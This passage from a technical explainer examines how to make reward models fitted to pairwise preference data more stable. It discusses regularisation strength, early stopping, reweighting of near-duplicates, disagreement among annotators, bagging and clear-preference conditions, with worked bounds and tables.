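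Sometimes accurate learning is impossible without stability. In one of their examples, the task is to find the centre of a cloud of points, but each coordinate of each point is missing with probability 1/2, and missing coordinates don't count towards the loss. With 10 points and more than 1,024 coordinates, the chance that at least one coordinate is missing from all 10 points is above 63%. A guess that is one unit off along this coordinate can have a training loss of zero and a test loss of 1/2. A small penalty on squared distance from the origin rules out such guesses, and if the penalty shrinks at the right rate as the amount of data grows, the test loss approaches the lowest possible value. Similarly, a penalty on a reward model's parameters rules out arbitrary weights on features that never differ within a training pair.

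According to *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013), if a supervised learning problem is learnable, every procedure that nearly minimises training loss is stable. Supervised learning includes fitting a reward model to recorded verdicts. In the general setting, the theorem proves only that some stable procedure exists and does not provide a way to construct it.

These results assume that all comparisons come from one fixed distribution, so they concern only finite-sample sensitivity.

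### How much a stronger penalty costs

With limited data, the strength of the penalty matters. Take the earlier linear reward, with features of length at most R and a penalty of λ times the squared length of the parameters. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss among those of length at most B. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* bounds how far the fit's expected test loss exceeds that of θ*, in two steps:

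1. The fit minimises training loss plus penalty, so its training loss is at most that of θ* plus λB². The average training loss of the fixed parameters θ* equals their expected test loss.
2. By the earlier stability argument, the fit's expected test loss exceeds its expected training loss by at most 4R²/(λn).

Together, these give

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{excess loss}] \le \lambda B^2 + \frac{4R^2}{\lambda n}$$

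The textbook has 8R² in the second term because its proof uses the curvature of only one of the two penalised losses it compares. Using the curvature of both losses reduces this to 4R².

The first term grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the bound is lowest at λ = 2R/(B√n). The table uses R = 1, B = 5 and n = 10,000.

| λ | Most that removing one comparison can change a score gap | Limit on excess loss |
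|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 1.01 |

Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.004 improves the guarantees on both stability and accuracy. Raising it above 0.004 improves the stability guarantee further but weakens the accuracy guarantee. At the best λ, both guaranteed limits shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves them.

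These limits are upper bounds that have to hold for every possible distribution of comparisons, not measurements of the excess loss. If annotators agreed 80% of the time on every pair, a constant reward would have an excess loss of only 0.19, so a limit of 0.20 does not guarantee that the fitted model beats a constant one. On a particular dataset, the most accurate λ could be well above or below 0.004. Developers also rarely know B, so the textbook recommends choosing λ with a validation set.

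Some of the stability that a penalty provides comes only from shrinking the scores. If a stronger penalty halved every score, edits to the data would move the scores half as much, but doubling β would restore the same policy. To see whether a penalty does more than rescale the scores, developers should compare changes in the scores with the typical gap between scores.

### Faster training and stability

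Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty, because a model that has taken fewer steps has had less opportunity to adapt to any one comparison. In *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) prove a lower bound on the sum of a step-by-step training method's uniform stability and its *optimisation error*, the amount by which its training loss exceeds the minimum. A method's expected excess test loss is at most this sum. For smooth convex losses, no method can guarantee an excess test loss below order 1/√n on every distribution, so the sum must also be at least of order 1/√n in the worst case.

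This means faster training is less stable. If the stability bound after T steps is s(T)/n, the optimisation error must be at least of order 1/s(T). This error shrinks as 1/T for ordinary gradient descent and as 1/T² for Nesterov's accelerated version. Ignoring constants, the accelerated method's error after 100 steps would be about 1/10,000, so its s(T) must be at least about 10,000, compared with about 100 for ordinary gradient descent.

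The result compares worst cases over all smooth convex losses, so a faster method may still be stable on a particular dataset. The 1/√n rate also does not apply directly to a full neural reward model.

### Fewer effective comparisons after reweighting

Weighted maximum likelihood makes the fit less sensitive to near-duplicates, but it uses the data less efficiently. Suppose that 50 of 100 responses are distinct and have a weight of 1 each, while the other 50 are near-duplicates that share the weight of one region, or 1/50 each. A common measure of how much information remains is the *effective sample size*:

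$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{51^2}{50 + 50 \times (1/50)^2} = \frac{2601}{50.02} \approx 52$$

If each response contributes one measurement and all the measurements are equally noisy, the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average over 52 responses. Keeping only one of the near-duplicates would leave 51 responses, so the other 49 together add about as much precision as one more distinct response.

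The loss is greater for comparisons, because each comparison's weight is the product of its two responses' weights. If annotators judge each of the 4,950 pairs once, the same formula gives about 1,327 effective comparisons, so standard errors are almost twice as large as with equal weights. The formula is exact for averages but only a rule of thumb for a Bradley-Terry fit.

The weights reduce precision without any benefit if all annotators share one Bradley-Terry model, because near-duplicates then stop mattering once there is enough data. If annotators have different preferences, the weights may be worth the loss of precision, which more comparisons can reduce.

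### What accuracy means when annotators disagree

Measuring a loss of accuracy requires knowing the correct reward. One choice that seems natural is the average of all annotators' rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover this average from comparisons, even with unlimited data. For any algorithm and any distance, some population of two annotators has an average reward further than that distance from the algorithm's output, even if we add the best constant to all scores.

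The proof needs only two responses, a and b. Each population below is split evenly into two groups, and each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model. The last two rows use different values of a parameter in the proof.

| Population | b's lead over a, first group | b's lead over a, second group | Average lead | Share of comparisons a wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1/3 |
| 2, moderate | 6.91 | −0.69 | 3.11 | 1/3 |
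| 2, extreme | 13.82 | −0.69 | 6.56 | 1/3 |

In the second and third rows, the first group almost always chooses b, so a stronger preference for b hardly changes its choices. The second group chooses a about two thirds of the time. The data are the same in all three cases, so an algorithm must return the same reward, even though the true average lead can be arbitrarily large.

When the groups differ in size, even the order of the responses can be wrong. If 30% of annotators prefer a by 10 points and 70% prefer b by 3 points, a again wins about a third of comparisons, but now a has the higher average reward. Procaccia and colleagues note that a 2022 result on separating mixed groups of annotators avoids this problem by requiring enough different responses.

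Developers therefore usually measure accuracy by something they can learn from comparisons, such as how well the reward model predicts new verdicts. The result depends on which pairs they test.

### Test pairs with the same skew

Developers often hold back some of their comparisons as a test set, so the test set has the same mix of pairs as the training data, including the near-duplicates. This favours the unweighted fit. With unlimited data and no penalty, no other set of scores, including those from a weighted fit, has a lower expected loss on that mix.

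Accuracy can be biased in the same way. In the earlier cycle from Procaccia and colleagues, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Ordinary fitting ranks the responses a, b, c when there is one version of each, but b, c, a when there are five versions of c. A weighted fit that gives the five versions together the weight of one keeps the original order. The next table shows how often each ranking predicts a verdict correctly. It leaves out comparisons between two versions of c, which no ranking can predict better than chance.

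| Ranking | Test pairs with five versions of c | Test pairs with one version of c |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (unweighted fit) | 57.3% | 51.6% |
| a, b, c (weighted fit) | 55.4% | 57.6% |

Weighting seems to lower accuracy by about two percentage points on the skewed test set, but it raises accuracy by six on the balanced one. The skewed test set is the right one to use if the reward model will mostly score versions of c after training, and the balanced one is right if the five versions were an accident of sampling.

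Weighting can improve accuracy even on a skewed test set, because the unweighted fit minimises the logistic loss, not the number of wrong predictions. In the earlier example with A, B and C, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, so ranking A first is more accurate with either one or two copies of C. Developers can check for bias by reporting results on both mixes, or by applying the same weights to the test pairs as to the training pairs. The Paris case study compared only average scores, so it does not show whether weighting made the reward model more or less accurate.

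### Averaging many reward models

*Bagging* trains the same kind of model on many random subsets of the data and averages the predictions. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett prove that this stabilises any model whose predictions stay within a fixed range, such as a reward model's predicted win rate for a given pair. Let p be the share of the data in each subset. With unlimited subsets, removing a comparison changes the prediction by more than ε for at most a share δ of comparisons, provided that

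$$\delta\,\varepsilon^2 \ge \frac{1}{4(n-1)} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reason is simplest when each comparison enters a subset independently with probability p. The effect of removing comparison i then equals the covariance between a subset's prediction and whether i is in the subset, divided by 1 − p. A prediction between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, and the individual comparisons together can account for no more than that variance. The squared effects of all comparisons therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)). For subsets with half the data (p = 1/2), this bound is 1/4, so at most 25 comparisons can each change the prediction by 0.1 or more, regardless of the dataset's size.

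Smaller subsets give more stability but leave each model with less data. The table uses 10,000 comparisons and δ = 1%.

| Comparisons per subset | Limit on the change for 99% of removals | Limit for the worst removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The limit in the last column is much weaker because a comparison can have a large effect in every subset that contains it. Soloff, Barber and Willett show that no better limit is possible without further assumptions. Their counterexample is a model that predicts 1 if the test point is in its training data and 0 otherwise. A single comparison that links two groups of responses could also remain influential after bagging.

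The guarantee also requires a lot of computing. With half-size subsets, limiting the change to 0.1 for 98% of removals takes about 4,800 models, which process as much data in total as 2,400 full training runs. With only ten models, the allowance for random variation between subsets exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Averaging ten independent runs still cuts the random variation between seeds to about a third, but if every run uses all the data, training and scoring both take ten times as much computation.

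Soloff, Barber and Willett tested bagging in simulations by averaging 10,000 models, each trained on half of the data. With 500 examples and 200 features, logistic regression was very unstable on its own but satisfied the stability guarantee with bagging. With 1,000 examples, it was about as stable without bagging as with it. Bagging also made a small neural network more stable, which had slightly exceeded the guaranteed limit on its own. The simulations didn't measure accuracy, so they don't show how much was lost by training each model on less data.

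Bagging a reward model takes less compute if we freeze the language model and bag only the scoring layer on top. The guarantee still applies in full as long as the language model was never trained on the comparisons. If it was, as in the ten-headed Gemma model discussed earlier, removing one comparison could change the features that every head uses, even heads whose subsets do not contain that comparison.

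Removing a response also removes several comparisons. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the bagging guarantee from one removed data point to several. Developers could also draw subsets of whole prompts, so that the original guarantee covers removing a prompt. But with only 278 prompts, as in the earlier privacy example, the limit for 99% of removals rises from 0.05 to 0.30.

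Bagging does not reduce composition sensitivity, because each large random subset has the same skewed mix of candidates as the full dataset.

### Clear preferences help with both

When one response is clearly the best, small errors in the scores rarely change which response ranks first. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, calculate how much this helps accuracy. They measure *regret*, the true reward lost by choosing the learned model's top-ranked response instead of the best one. They use a number α between 0 and 1 to describe how clear the preferences are. They assume that the share of prompts where the best response beats an alternative with a probability within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). With α = 0.5, halving t halves this limit.

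If Δ is the mean squared error of the learned scores, regret is at most of order

$$\Delta^{\,1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

If Δ = 0.01 and we ignore constants, the limit is 0.22 without any condition on clarity, 0.10 with α = 0.5, and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1.

The data required also depends on the number of input dimensions and how smooth the true reward is. With 10 dimensions and a smoothness of 2, halving the limit on regret takes about 2 million times as much data without the condition, 16,000 times as much with α = 0.5, and 128 times as much as α approaches 1. Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so these rates are too pessimistic to predict how much data a real reward model needs.

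Near-duplicates can make the condition fail. If every prompt has a close paraphrase of the best response, each beats the other about half the time, so every prompt contains a near-tie. The theorem then no longer guarantees its faster rate, even though choosing the paraphrase barely lowers the reward. Luo and colleagues also assume one true reward function. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer another because their values differ, discarding the pair as unclear would hide a real disagreement and change the mix of comparisons.

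### What developers give up

The table compares the main ways to make a reward model or its rankings more stable.

| Remedy | Sensitivity it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty or earlier stopping | Finite-sample | Accuracy, once past the best setting |
| Weighting responses by their distance from others | Composition | Precision, so developers need more comparisons |
| Bagging | Finite-sample, including seeds | Computing time, and some accuracy if subsets are small |
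| Returning extra responses at near-ties, as Liang and colleagues do | Finite-sample changes in rankings | Decisiveness |
| Noise for differential privacy | Finite-sample | Accuracy, and privacy budget (the total ε allowed) with each new fit to the same data |

Combining bagging with weights would address both kinds of sensitivity, but both would reduce the effective sample size. In the example with 50 near-duplicates, a subset with half of the responses would have an effective sample size of only about 27.
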